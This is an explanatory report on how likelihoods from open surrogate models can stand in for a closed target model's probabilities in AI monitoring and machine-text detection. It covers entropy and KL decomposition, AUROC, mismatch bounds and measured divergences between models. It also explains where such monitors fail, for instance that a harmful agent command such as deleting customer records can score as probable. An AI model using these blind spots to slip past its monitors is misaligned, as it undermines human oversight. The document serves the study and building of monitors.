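# How well surrogate models' likelihoods stand in for a black-box target model

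## What is a surrogate model, and why would a monitor need one?

Given the start of a passage, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot or an agent produces its output by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The probabilities are useful for monitoring the model because they show things the finished text does not, such as whether a name in an answer was a near-certain choice or one of forty close contenders.

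Usually only a model's developer can read its probabilities. A company that rents the model, an auditor, or a teacher checking essays gets only the text. Such a monitor can run the text through a second model, called the surrogate, whose probabilities are readable, and use those instead of the hidden model's. The hidden model is called the target. Research papers more often call the target the "source model" and the surrogate a "proxy"; *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses "delegate".

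Most of the experience with surrogates comes from detecting machine-written text. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. The surrogate computes a probability for each piece of a suspicious text, a detector combines those probabilities into one score, and the score determines whether the text is labelled "human" or "machine". A monitor for other problems, such as factual errors or dangerous actions, would use the same pipeline, but the score would be meant to indicate those problems instead.

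### From tokens to a likelihood

The pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. At each position in a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

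Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, but a few tokens often hold most of the probability. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.28. To write, the system draws one token, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next position. Users can often change the probabilities before the draw. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a "temperature" setting that makes the output more or less random and another setting that adds a chosen amount to the logits of particular tokens.

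Scoring runs the same machinery on a text that already exists. The model draws nothing; the monitor reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Here is "The kettle boiled over." with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given what came before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| kettle | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| boiled | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| over | 0.1 | −2.30 |
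| . | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the middle column, 0.000005. For a page of text, the product would be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, so in practice everyone adds logarithms instead. The sum of the last column, about −12.2, is the log-likelihood of the sentence. More than half of it comes from "kettle", since many nouns could have followed "The".

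Log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, however ordinary the text is. To compare texts of different lengths, a monitor divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which gives −2.44 per token here. Perplexity is *e* raised to minus that average, or about 11.5. This means that the sentence was as hard to predict, on average, as if each token had been drawn from eleven or twelve equally likely ones. Average log-likelihood and perplexity carry the same information, and Bao and colleagues list them as equivalent.

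Now suppose another model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.01 and agrees with the first on all the other tokens. The log-likelihood rises to −10.6 and the perplexity drops to 8.3. The two models can differ without either being wrong, because a likelihood depends on the model as well as the text. A surrogate's likelihood therefore describes the surrogate, and we need evidence to determine whether it is also informative about the target.

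### What an outsider can get from a deployed model

*A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) groups detection methods by how much access the detector has to the target model. With the most access, the detector has the model's complete weights and can compute any of its output probabilities. With less, it receives only some of those probabilities, such as those of the five most probable tokens at each position, which OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 returned. In the remaining cases it has only text, either with the name of the target model or, as with the teacher and the essays, without it.

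Interfaces also differ in whose text they can score. According to Bao and colleagues, the older completion interfaces for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 returned probabilities for the *input* tokens as well as for a few top-ranked alternatives. An outsider could therefore paste in an essay of unknown origin and have the model score it. The interface that OpenAI now documents returns log probabilities for *output* tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, though support varies by model. A customer can use these to monitor the model's answers as it generates them, but not to score text from elsewhere.

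By late 2026 the leading models mostly no longer offer even this. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the general rule that developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much hidden working the model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do, so they may still return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none". If the same rule applies to them, they never return log probabilities. The guide also says that the interface does not show the reasoning tokens, so a monitor lacks both the probabilities and part of the text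 on which the visible answer depended.

Anthropic lets customers use its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probability requests as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". These requests produce no error message, so a monitoring script written for another provider would keep running without collecting any log-probabilities.

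Google offered log probabilities for its Gemini models, then left them out of newer ones within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a July 2025 guide from Google, showed customers of its Vertex AI cloud service how to request the log probability of each token a Gemini model chose, plus those of 1 to 20 alternatives. By August 2026, a user posting as J_Kvt had reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply on Google's developer forum was that this is "WAI" (working as intended) for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, but this one is consistent with the user's results.

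These withdrawals break existing applications. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using log probabilities to gauge confidence in a model's answers from retrieved documents, and having to stop when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested GPT-5.2 and found that it returned the log probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when they requested two or more alternatives.

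The same problem has affected research methods. Bao and colleagues designed Glimpse to estimate a commercial model's full distribution from the few probabilities that its interface returned. Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer provides the GPT-4 outputs that Glimpse's default version relied on. Several of Glimpse's scoring models have gone too, including babbage-002, davinci-002 and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the date on which its own service would shut down all three.

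An open surrogate avoids this problem because the monitor keeps a copy that nobody outside can change or retire. Wong and colleagues count this as an advantage in its own right, because a detector that calls a commercial interface for every text is exposed to silent updates of the model behind it. A monitor might therefore prefer a local surrogate even when the target still returns some probabilities, despite the drawback that the surrogate is a different model.

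The literature uses "black-box" in two senses. Yang and colleagues apply it to the target, so detection is black-box when the detector cannot read the target's output probabilities. Bao and colleagues apply it to the scoring model, and they note the difference. As a result, Fast-DetectGPT, which scores text from GPT-4 with a small open model, has been given both labels. Bao and colleagues call it white-box because the scorer is open, while Wong and colleagues list it among black-box methods because the target is closed. In discussions of oversight, the target is the closed model and the surrogate is open by design.

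### Three different questions

People use a surrogate's score for at least three purposes, and a surrogate that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

A surrogate can help detect machine-written text even if its probabilities are incorrect, as long as machine-written texts tend to score differently from human ones under it. For example, if the surrogate gave every text a slightly lower average log-probability per token than the target would, by the same amount each time, the texts would stay in the same order and the detector would work just as well as it would with the target's own probabilities.

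A monitor might need to estimate how probable an output was for the target, in order to detect when a deployed agent does something it would rarely do, or when someone has swapped the model behind an interface. This requires accurate probabilities as well as the correct ranking of outputs, so an error that doesn't affect a detector can still make the estimate useless. For example, if the surrogate overstates the surprise (negative log-probability) of each token by 0.1 nats, its perplexity is only about 10 per cent too high. But over a 500-token answer the error adds up to 50 nats, and the surrogate underestimates the answer's probability by a factor of *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

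Whichever surrogate a monitor uses, an output can be probable and still be wrong or harmful. Language models assign high probability to typical text, and errors usually take familiar forms. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may well score better than a true sentence about an obscure village, and a command that deletes a customer's records may be a predictable line in a clean-up script. Even matched scoring, which uses the target's own probabilities, has this problem, and a surrogate adds another because its probabilities differ from the target's. Low probability can still be a useful hint of error, but its usefulness has to be tested on the kind of error in question. Success at detecting machine-written text is not enough to establish it.

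### How to read a detector's results

Nearly all the evidence on surrogates is reported as AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text.

Suppose a detector scores each text by its average log-likelihood per token and treats higher scores as a sign of machine text. Four machine-written texts score −1.8, −2.0, −2.4 and −3.1, and five human texts score −2.2, −2.7, −2.9, −3.3 and −3.6. The two highest-scoring machine texts score above all five human texts, the next scores above four, and the last scores above two. The detector therefore ranks 16 of the 20 possible machine-human pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 would mean that human texts usually score higher, so the scores would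 still carry information, but anyone who trusted the detector as built would be wrong most of the time.

The AUROC of 0.80 measures how well the scores rank the texts, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. To flag texts, the monitor has to choose a threshold, and its error rates depend on that choice. If it flags everything above −2.5, it catches three of the four machine texts and wrongly flags one of the five human texts, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. If it raises the threshold to −2.1, it flags no human texts but catches only two of the machine texts.

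Yang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 may differ greatly in quality for their users. Suppose one detector ranks 99 per cent of machine texts above every human text and the other 1 per cent below them all. It can catch 99 per cent of machine texts with no false alarms. Suppose a second detector ranks every machine text above 99 per cent of human texts but below the remaining 1 per cent. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it catches nothing for a user who can accept false alarms on only 0.5 per cent of human texts. For this reason, some of the studies that Yang and colleagues survey also report the share of machine texts caught at a fixed false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and one study reports it at a rate as low as one in a million.

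The rarer harmful actions are, the lower a monitor's false-positive rate has to be. If an agent performs 100,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones.

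## What does a surrogate's likelihood measure when another model wrote the text?

A surrogate's average negative log-likelihood on the target's text is the sum of the target's entropy and the KL divergence between the two models. The entropy is high when the target often has many plausible next tokens, and the divergence grows as the models' probabilities differ more. Someone monitoring a closed model can measure only the sum.

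### Where the two parts come from

Call the target's distribution P and the surrogate's Q. The surprise of an outcome *x* under Q is −log Q(*x*), and the target produces *x* with probability P(*x*). To get the average surprise of the target's output, multiply each outcome's surprise under Q by its probability under P and add up the results. This average is the cross-entropy of P and Q. Each surprise splits into two terms:

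−log Q(*x*) = −log P(*x*) + log [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)]

The first term, averaged over the target's output, is the target's entropy, H(P). The second is the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q). So:

average surprise under Q = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

Because KL divergence is never negative, on average a surrogate cannot give the target's text a higher log-likelihood than the target does, although it can for a particular text.

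Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the target draws every token independently with probabilities P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In nats, the surprises under P are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. A surrogate with Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has surprises of 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, which average 0.89 when weighted by the target's probabilities. The difference, 0.085 nats per token, is the KL divergence. The second token is less surprising under Q than under P, but the target writes the first token far more often, and that token is less surprising under P.

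The KL divergences at each position add up over a whole text, so the total grows with length. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) explains KL divergence as extra code length. Compressing the target's text with the surrogate's probabilities would produce a file longer by this amount, on average, than compressing it with the target's own.

A monitor usually scores a single text, not an average over everything the target might write. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that this matters less as the text gets longer. The per-token surprise of a single text concentrates around the cross-entropy of the two models along that text, and the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with length. Halving the deviation at the same confidence level takes about four times as much text.

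The theorem covers the worst case, and its constants are large. If the smallest non-zero probability that either model gives a token is one in a million, it takes hundreds of thousands of tokens to guarantee accuracy within 0.5 nats with 95 per cent probability. Scores can converge over far fewer tokens. In the three-token example, the standard deviation of the average over 100 tokens is only 0.03 nats.

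The average surprise is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a token that the target can write, as Radvand and colleagues point out. When two models split text into tokens differently, their per-token averages are not comparable. Radvand and colleagues handle this in theory by expressing both models' distributions over raw text in a single tokenizer. The log-likelihood vector paper divides by the number of bytes instead, which is easier.

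### One total, many possible targets

Suppose a second target writes the first token 79 per cent of the time, the third token 21 per cent of the time, and the second token never. Its entropy is 0.51 nats and its KL divergence from Q is 0.37, which again sum to about 0.89. The surrogate's average score is therefore the same for both targets, although the second is much more predictable and its divergence from the surrogate is more than four times as large. A low score is also ambiguous, because the target may resemble the surrogate or may just be very predictable and produce tokens that the surrogate also rates as likely.

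The monitor can compute the surrogate's own entropy at every position, and comparing a text's score with that entropy tests whether the text is typical of the surrogate. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy of the model that wrote it. A text from ChatGPT o1 Pro, scored by Llama 3.1 8B, was several standard deviations above Llama's entropy, so it was clearly not typical Llama output. But a score close to the surrogate's entropy does not mean that the target is close to the surrogate. Text written by Q averages 1.03 nats under Q, but so does text from a target with probabilities (0.58, 0.12, 0.30), whose KL divergence of 0.098 is larger than P's.

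Researchers who build diffusion language models face the same ambiguity. These models produce text by repeatedly refining many positions at once, and their exact likelihoods usually take too much computation to be practical. Researchers often report "generative perplexity" instead, which is the perplexity of the model's samples under an existing surrogate model, typically GPT-2 Large.

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that generative perplexity is *e* raised to the sum of entropy and KL divergence. If the entropy falls by 0.2 nats per token while the KL divergence stays the same, the perplexity drops by 18 per cent even though the model is no closer to the scorer. In their comparison of three diffusion models, changing the sampling temperatures within 0.875 to 1.0 reversed the ranking. Anyone monitoring a deployed model should expect similar effects, because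 the surrogate's scores can improve when an operator lowers the temperature, even if nobody has changed the model's weights.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, went much further, testing generators that have learned no grammar. One of them repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus in order of frequency. Its output is gibberish, but its generative perplexity was 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Genuine text from the corpus scored 17.1. Because this generator always produces the same text, its entropy is zero, and all of its average surprise (about 3 nats per token) is KL divergence. Franca and Tong also prove that a generator gets the best possible score by always producing the text most probable under the scorer, so even samples from the scorer itself score worse.

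A monitor could try to estimate the target's entropy from its texts and subtract it. Pynadath and colleagues use the variety of tokens within a sample as a rough substitute for entropy, and argue that it ranks ordinary models well enough. They then vary the temperature to compare models at matched values of this measure. The substitute fails badly for the repeating generator, whose within-sample variety was 5.93 nats, against 5.48 for genuine text, although its true entropy was zero. Franca and Tong conclude that nobody can estimate the entropy of whole texts from samples of a practical size without strong assumptions about the texts' structure. The matched comparison also requires control over the target's temperature, which an outside monitor may not have.

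When both models' distributions are available, the cross-entropy between them is easy to split into the first model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the second. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, used this split to study detectors that combine two open scoring models. They had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue human-written openings, with and without a task instruction, and measured the cross-entropy between the two scoring models along each text. It was lower on the instructed texts, but the main reason differed by dataset. On CNN/DailyMail news articles and WikiText, the two scoring models agreed more closely, while on the question-answering datasets SQuAD and ELI5, the first scoring model's predictions were more certain.

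With several surrogates, a monitor can measure how much further one is from the target than another without seeing P. When they all score the same texts from one target, each average score includes the same H(P), so any difference between the averages is a difference in KL divergence. For example, a surrogate with Q′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) gives the target's text an average surprise of 1.44 nats per token, which is 0.55 more than Q does, so Q′ is 0.55 nats per token further from the target.

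The lowest total is also an upper limit on the target's entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) used this to put the entropy of a text collection at no more than about 0.71 bits per byte, the lowest average among the models it compared. The true entropy could be well below this if all the models share the same weakness.

### Ranking texts and estimating probabilities

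We can show how mismatch affects a detector by adding a human writer who uses the three tokens with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The detector treats low average surprise as a sign of machine text, so it works only if the human's text has higher average surprise than the target's. The table also includes an overconfident surrogate that assigns probability 0.98 to the first token and 0.01 to each of the others. All values in the table except the AUROC are in nats per token.

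| Scoring model | KL from target | Surprise of target's text | Surprise of human text | Gap | AUROC, 25-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (the target itself) | 0 | 0.802 | 1.316 | 0.514 | 0.99 |
| Q (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 0.887 | 1.121 | 0.234 | 0.99 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.594 | 1.396 | 2.771 | 1.375 | 0.99 |
| Q′ (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.635 | 1.437 | 1.213 | −0.224 | 0.01 |

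With Q in place of P, the gap shrinks by more than half, from 0.51 to 0.23. The detector still ranks texts almost as well, because scores under Q also vary less from text to text. The overconfident surrogate has a much wider gap than the target, but its scores are also more spread out, so it ranks texts no better. Q′ ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, and the monitor would need labelled texts from the target to find out that it should reverse the scores.

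The sum from the start of this section explains the reversal. Human text also has an entropy and a KL divergence from the surrogate. If R is the human writer's distribution and S is whichever model does the scoring, then:

gap = [H(R) − H(P)] + KL(R‖S) − KL(P‖S)

The entropy difference in brackets is 0.29 nats for any surrogate, because the human writer spreads choices more evenly than the target does. Q is closer to the human (0.03 nats) than to the target (0.085), which narrows the gap slightly but leaves it positive. Q′ is 0.12 nats from the human and 0.63 from the target, and this difference of 0.51 exceeds the entropy difference, so the gap becomes negative. A surrogate can therefore resemble human writing more than it resembles the target and still be a good detector, if the target's text is sufficiently less varied than the human's.

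The overconfident surrogate and Q′ have almost the same KL divergence from the target, but the overconfident surrogate is an excellent detector, while Q′ ranks nearly all the texts backwards. KL divergence measures how much a surrogate disagrees with the target but does not show which tokens they disagree on. Detection only requires ranking the texts correctly, and the overconfident surrogate does this even though its probabilities are badly wrong.

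Estimating how probable an output was for the target is harder. Even Q, the best surrogate in the table, understates the log-likelihood of a 100-token text from the target by 8.5 nats on average. If the monitor knew this figure, it could correct the average error by adding 8.5 nats to every estimate. But the error varies between texts with a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the corrected probability of a single text would typically still be wrong by a factor of tens.

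### The mismatch risk bound

Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, propose a general limit on the harm that a mismatched surrogate can do. Let T be a scoring rule that gives each text a number between −B and B. Write μ* for the average of T over texts from the target, and μ_proxy for its average over texts from the surrogate. Their "mismatch risk bound" is:

|μ* − μ_proxy| ≤ B √(2 KL(P‖Q))

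The proof starts from the difference between the averages, which is the sum, over all texts, of T(*x*) × [P(*x*) − Q(*x*)]. Since |T(*x*)| is at most B, the difference is at most B times the sum of |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|. That sum is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Multiplying by 2B gives the bound.

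The bound can be checked on a single token from the example, with surprise under Q as the scoring rule T. The largest value of T, and therefore B, is 1.61. The target's tokens average 0.89 and the surrogate's own average 1.03, a difference of 0.14, while the bound allows 0.66. Almost all of the slack comes from replacing T by its largest possible size. Pinsker's inequality adds little, since it limits the total variation distance to 0.206 and the true value is 0.200.

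The bound soon becomes uninformative on longer texts. Both averages lie between −B and B, so they can differ by at most 2B for any two models. Once the KL divergence over the whole text exceeds 2 nats, the right-hand side is larger than 2B and no longer limits the difference. At 0.085 nats per token, the example passes 2 nats at 24 tokens. The bound is usually uninformative for real models too. Among the 1,018 models in the log-likelihood vector paper, the nearest neighbour of Llama-3-8B that was not a copy of it was about 7 nats away, on texts averaging 972 bytes.

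In the example, applying the bound to one token at a time would avoid the problem, because every token comes from the same distribution. This doesn't carry over directly to real models. Their probabilities at each position depend on all the preceding text, and texts written by the two models soon differ.

A sharper inequality doesn't help much either. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists alternatives for the range where Pinsker's inequality is vacuous. One is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the total variation distance to √(1 − *e*^(−KL)). Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it as "simple yet never vacuous". It would limit the difference to 1.86B at 2 nats and 1.999B at 7 nats, both too close to 2B to be useful to a monitor.

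When the score is a log-likelihood, B is large enough to be a problem even for very short texts. If the smallest probability the surrogate can give a token is one in a million, B is 13.8 nats for a per-token average. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 nats would then require a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats over the whole text.

A more basic problem is that the bound compares text from the target with text from the surrogate under a fixed scoring rule. A monitor that switches to a surrogate still scores the target's text, but computes the score from Q instead of P. Detectors don't normally score text that the surrogate wrote, so μ_proxy is not the average that the monitor would observe. For log-likelihood, the monitor's switch raises the average surprise of the target's text by exactly KL(P‖Q), without the bound's square root or B.

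The bound does not account for human text. When Q replaces P in the example, the gap between human and machine text shrinks by 0.28 nats. Of this, 0.085 comes from the target's text becoming more surprising and 0.195 from the human text becoming less surprising. KL(P‖Q) does not measure the change in human text because it weights each token by how often the target writes it, so tokens that humans use and the target avoids hardly count. Even an accurate limit on the gap would not determine the AUROC, which also depends on how widely the scores spread.

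*DALD* (2024), a paper on fitting surrogates to a target's text, includes a theorem about Fast-DetectGPT's curvature score that allows the scoring rule to change with the surrogate. Suppose machine texts score at least Δ higher than human texts when the target does the scoring. The theorem says that at least a third of this gap remains when the surrogate does the scoring, provided the KL divergence between the two models is small enough at each token. This limit gets stricter as texts get longer. For Δ = 3 and 200 tokens, it is about four millionths of a nat per token, ignoring an unspecified constant.

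The proof also needs every token in the scored text to have a reasonably large probability, and a single unusual noun can break this condition. Its assumption about KL divergence covers only texts from the target, but the proof also applies it to human passages. The theorem is best read as showing that a nearly perfect copy of the target would preserve the curvature score. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not rule out good detection by surrogates much further from the target.

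Sun and colleagues argue from their bound that the best surrogate in a pool is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the target, and they build a system that tries to pick it for each text. The bound does not imply this, because a surrogate with a lower limit on its possible error may still have a larger actual error. In the example, the overconfident surrogate detects about as well as Q although it is seven times as far from the target. Choosing the closest surrogate may still be a sensible rule of thumb, since four of the five scores they tested did better on average when the surrogate was the model that wrote the text. The exception was the entropy score, which had an AUROC of 0.55 with the matching model and about 0.7 with the others.

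## How far apart are language models' probability distributions?

A monitor cannot separate KL divergence from entropy when the target is closed, but researchers can measure the divergence between two open models because both models' probabilities are available. These measurements give some idea of which surrogates are likely to be close to a target, and on which tokens even closely related models differ.

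### Log-likelihood vectors

Measuring KL divergence directly between every pair of 1,018 models would require generating text with each model and scoring it with all the others, about a million combinations. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* describes an estimate that requires less computation, in which every model scores the same 10,000 texts once. The texts are passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, an open collection of web pages, research papers, code and other writing.

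Each model's 10,000 log-likelihoods make up its log-likelihood vector. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix with one row per model and one column per text. Here is a small invented matrix, in nats:

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average | Row after subtracting its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −120 | −140 | −120 | 20, 0, −20 |
| B | −106 | −120 | −146 | −124 | 18, 4, −22 |
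| C | −130 | −120 | −110 | −120 | −10, 0, 10 |

The next step is to centre the matrix. Subtracting each row's average removes a model's general tendency to give high or low likelihoods. Subtracting each column's average then removes what the models have in common, such as finding a certain text hard to predict. The column step doesn't change the distance between any two models, because it shifts them all equally. If q_i is the centred row for model *i* and N is the number of texts, the estimate is:

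2·KL(p_i, p_j) ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / N

The right-hand side is the squared difference between the two rows, averaged over the texts. Models A and B differ by 2, −4 and 2, so the average square is 8 and the estimated KL divergence is half that, 4 nats per text. Models A and C differ by 30, 0 and −30, which gives 300 nats. A and C have the same average log-likelihood, but they assign different relative likelihoods to the texts.

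The averaged square is the variance of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. KL divergence is an average of such differences, and for two similar distributions it is close to half the variance. In the three-token example from the previous section, the KL divergence from P to Q is 0.085 nats and half the variance is 0.076. The estimate gets worse as the distributions become less similar. For the overconfident surrogate, the KL divergence is 0.59 nats and half the variance is 1.03.

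The proof of the formula assumes that all the models are close to the distribution that produced the texts. The log-likelihood vector paper reports two checks on real models. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a per-token variant of the distance had a correlation of 0.89 with the exact KL divergence across texts. For pairs drawn from 287 models, the correlation was 0.90, but with another estimate of the divergence, because exact values for whole texts are impractical to compute. These correlations show that larger distances go with larger divergences, but not that the distances match the divergences in size, and the paper warns that the per-token variant tends to overestimate.

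Centring also hides some differences. If one model's log-likelihood for every text were 5 nats lower than another's, the distance between them would be zero, even though their probabilities for each text would differ by a factor of about 150. The estimate is the same in both directions, while true KL divergence usually depends on the direction. For example, the KL divergence from the overconfident surrogate to P is 0.28 nats, less than half the value in the other direction.

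The method compares models only on the chosen texts, which is its most serious limitation for oversight. Two models could assign almost the same likelihoods to passages from the Pile and still respond differently to a request for malware or, as agents, issue different commands after an error message. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* reports that a fresh sample of 10,000 Pile texts gave nearly the same distances between training checkpoints (a correlation of 0.99), but it did not test other kinds of text.

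### Bits per byte

Models often have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so their average log-likelihoods per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte passage the same log-likelihood, −600 nats, but one tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. The averages per token are −3.0 and −2.4, but the average per byte is −0.6 for both models because the number of bytes depends only on the text.

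Token-by-token KL divergence also requires both models to assign probabilities to the same set of tokens. For this reason, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) did not compare different model families in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They suggest that later work could first convert each model's predictions into probabilities for bytes or words.

The KL-scale paper therefore reports its distances in bits per byte. The figures for checkpoints (copies saved during training), seeds and model sizes come from Pythia, an open series of models all trained on the Pile. A seed fixes a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Quantized copies store each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

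| Models compared | Median KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Same model, different seeds | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
| Different sizes in one series | 0.48 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
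| Random pair from all types | 2.2 |

A token of English text averages about four bytes, so a 200-token passage has about 800 bytes. At a gap of 0.40 bits per byte, a base model's total surprisal on a passage written by its fine-tuned version would be 320 bits higher than the fine-tuned version's own. That is 222 nats, or 1.1 nats per token, which is enough to triple the perplexity.

Within a series, the distance between models depends a good deal on their sizes. The Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters are 0.21 bits per byte apart, but the one with 410 million is 1.7 bits per byte from the largest, nearly as far as a random pair of models. A small surrogate may therefore be a poor match even if it comes from the target's own series.

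In the log-likelihood vector paper, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was 0.36 bits per byte from its own chat version, but only 0.19 from another DeepSeek base model with a different architecture. CodeGemma-2B, a Google model for programming, was 2.5 bits per byte from the nearest of the other 1,017 models.

But the absolute numbers on this scale are doubtful. At face value, 2.2 bits per byte would mean that a typical other model's loss on one model's text is 6 nats per token higher than the loss of the model that wrote it, which multiplies the perplexity by more than 400. Direct measurements of quantized copies are also far lower than the scale's figures. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared the distributions of original models and their compressed copies at every position in the same text. The median KL divergence was 0.0009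 nats per token for 8-bit copies and 0.108 for 4-bit copies. The scale's figures convert to about 1.2 nats per token for 8-bit copies, more than a thousand times as much, and about 1.4 for 4-bit copies, about 13 times as much.

The two papers used different models, texts and quantization methods, but these differences are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. A more likely cause is that the vector method computes its variance over whole texts. Suppose a copy adds 0.1 nats of surprise per token on half of a set of 250-token texts and nothing on the rest. The extra surprise per text is then either 25 nats or zero, an average of 12.5. Half the variance is 78 nats, about six times too much, because the variance from a consistent shift grows with the square of the text's length. Quantization seems to shift the scores consistently. Across eight Llama-2 models, the changes that 8-bit storage made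 to the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

The scale is still useful for telling closely related models from unrelated ones, but its finer ordering is unreliable. It places an 8-bit copy of a model further from the original than a model trained from a different seed, which is hard to believe given Felicio's measurements. The 222 nats for the 200-token passage may be a large overestimate for the same reason.

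### Which tokens models disagree on

Fehlauer and colleagues measured KL divergence token by token between same-size Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart as they started to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started.

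At the end of training, the models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training. This is a problem for a monitor that checks for factual errors, because names and technical terms are often rare. However, the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger models would agree more.

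The same average KL divergence can come from large disagreements on a few tokens or small ones on many. In Felicio's data, a few tokens account for most of the divergence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the divergence on ordinary text is spread more evenly. At the same average divergence, the model's most probable token therefore changes less often on GSM8K than on ordinary text. Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies, measured on different models and texts, whose rates of such changes differed by at least 10 per cent. In 11 per cent of the pairs, the copy with the lower KL divergence had the higher rate of changes. Total variation distance, which appeared in the proof of the mismatch risk bound, gave the wrong order in only 1 per cent.

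Two language models with similar probability distributions can still differ in competence. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, setting some of its weights to zero, with two methods. Each pruned model was about 0.10 nats per token from the original on GSM8K, but one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Acceptance rates in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, which makes large models run faster, gives a direct measure of total variation. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model gives a proposed token probability *p* and the draft gives it *q*, the system accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft gave less probability than the large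 model did. The final text follows the large model's distribution exactly.

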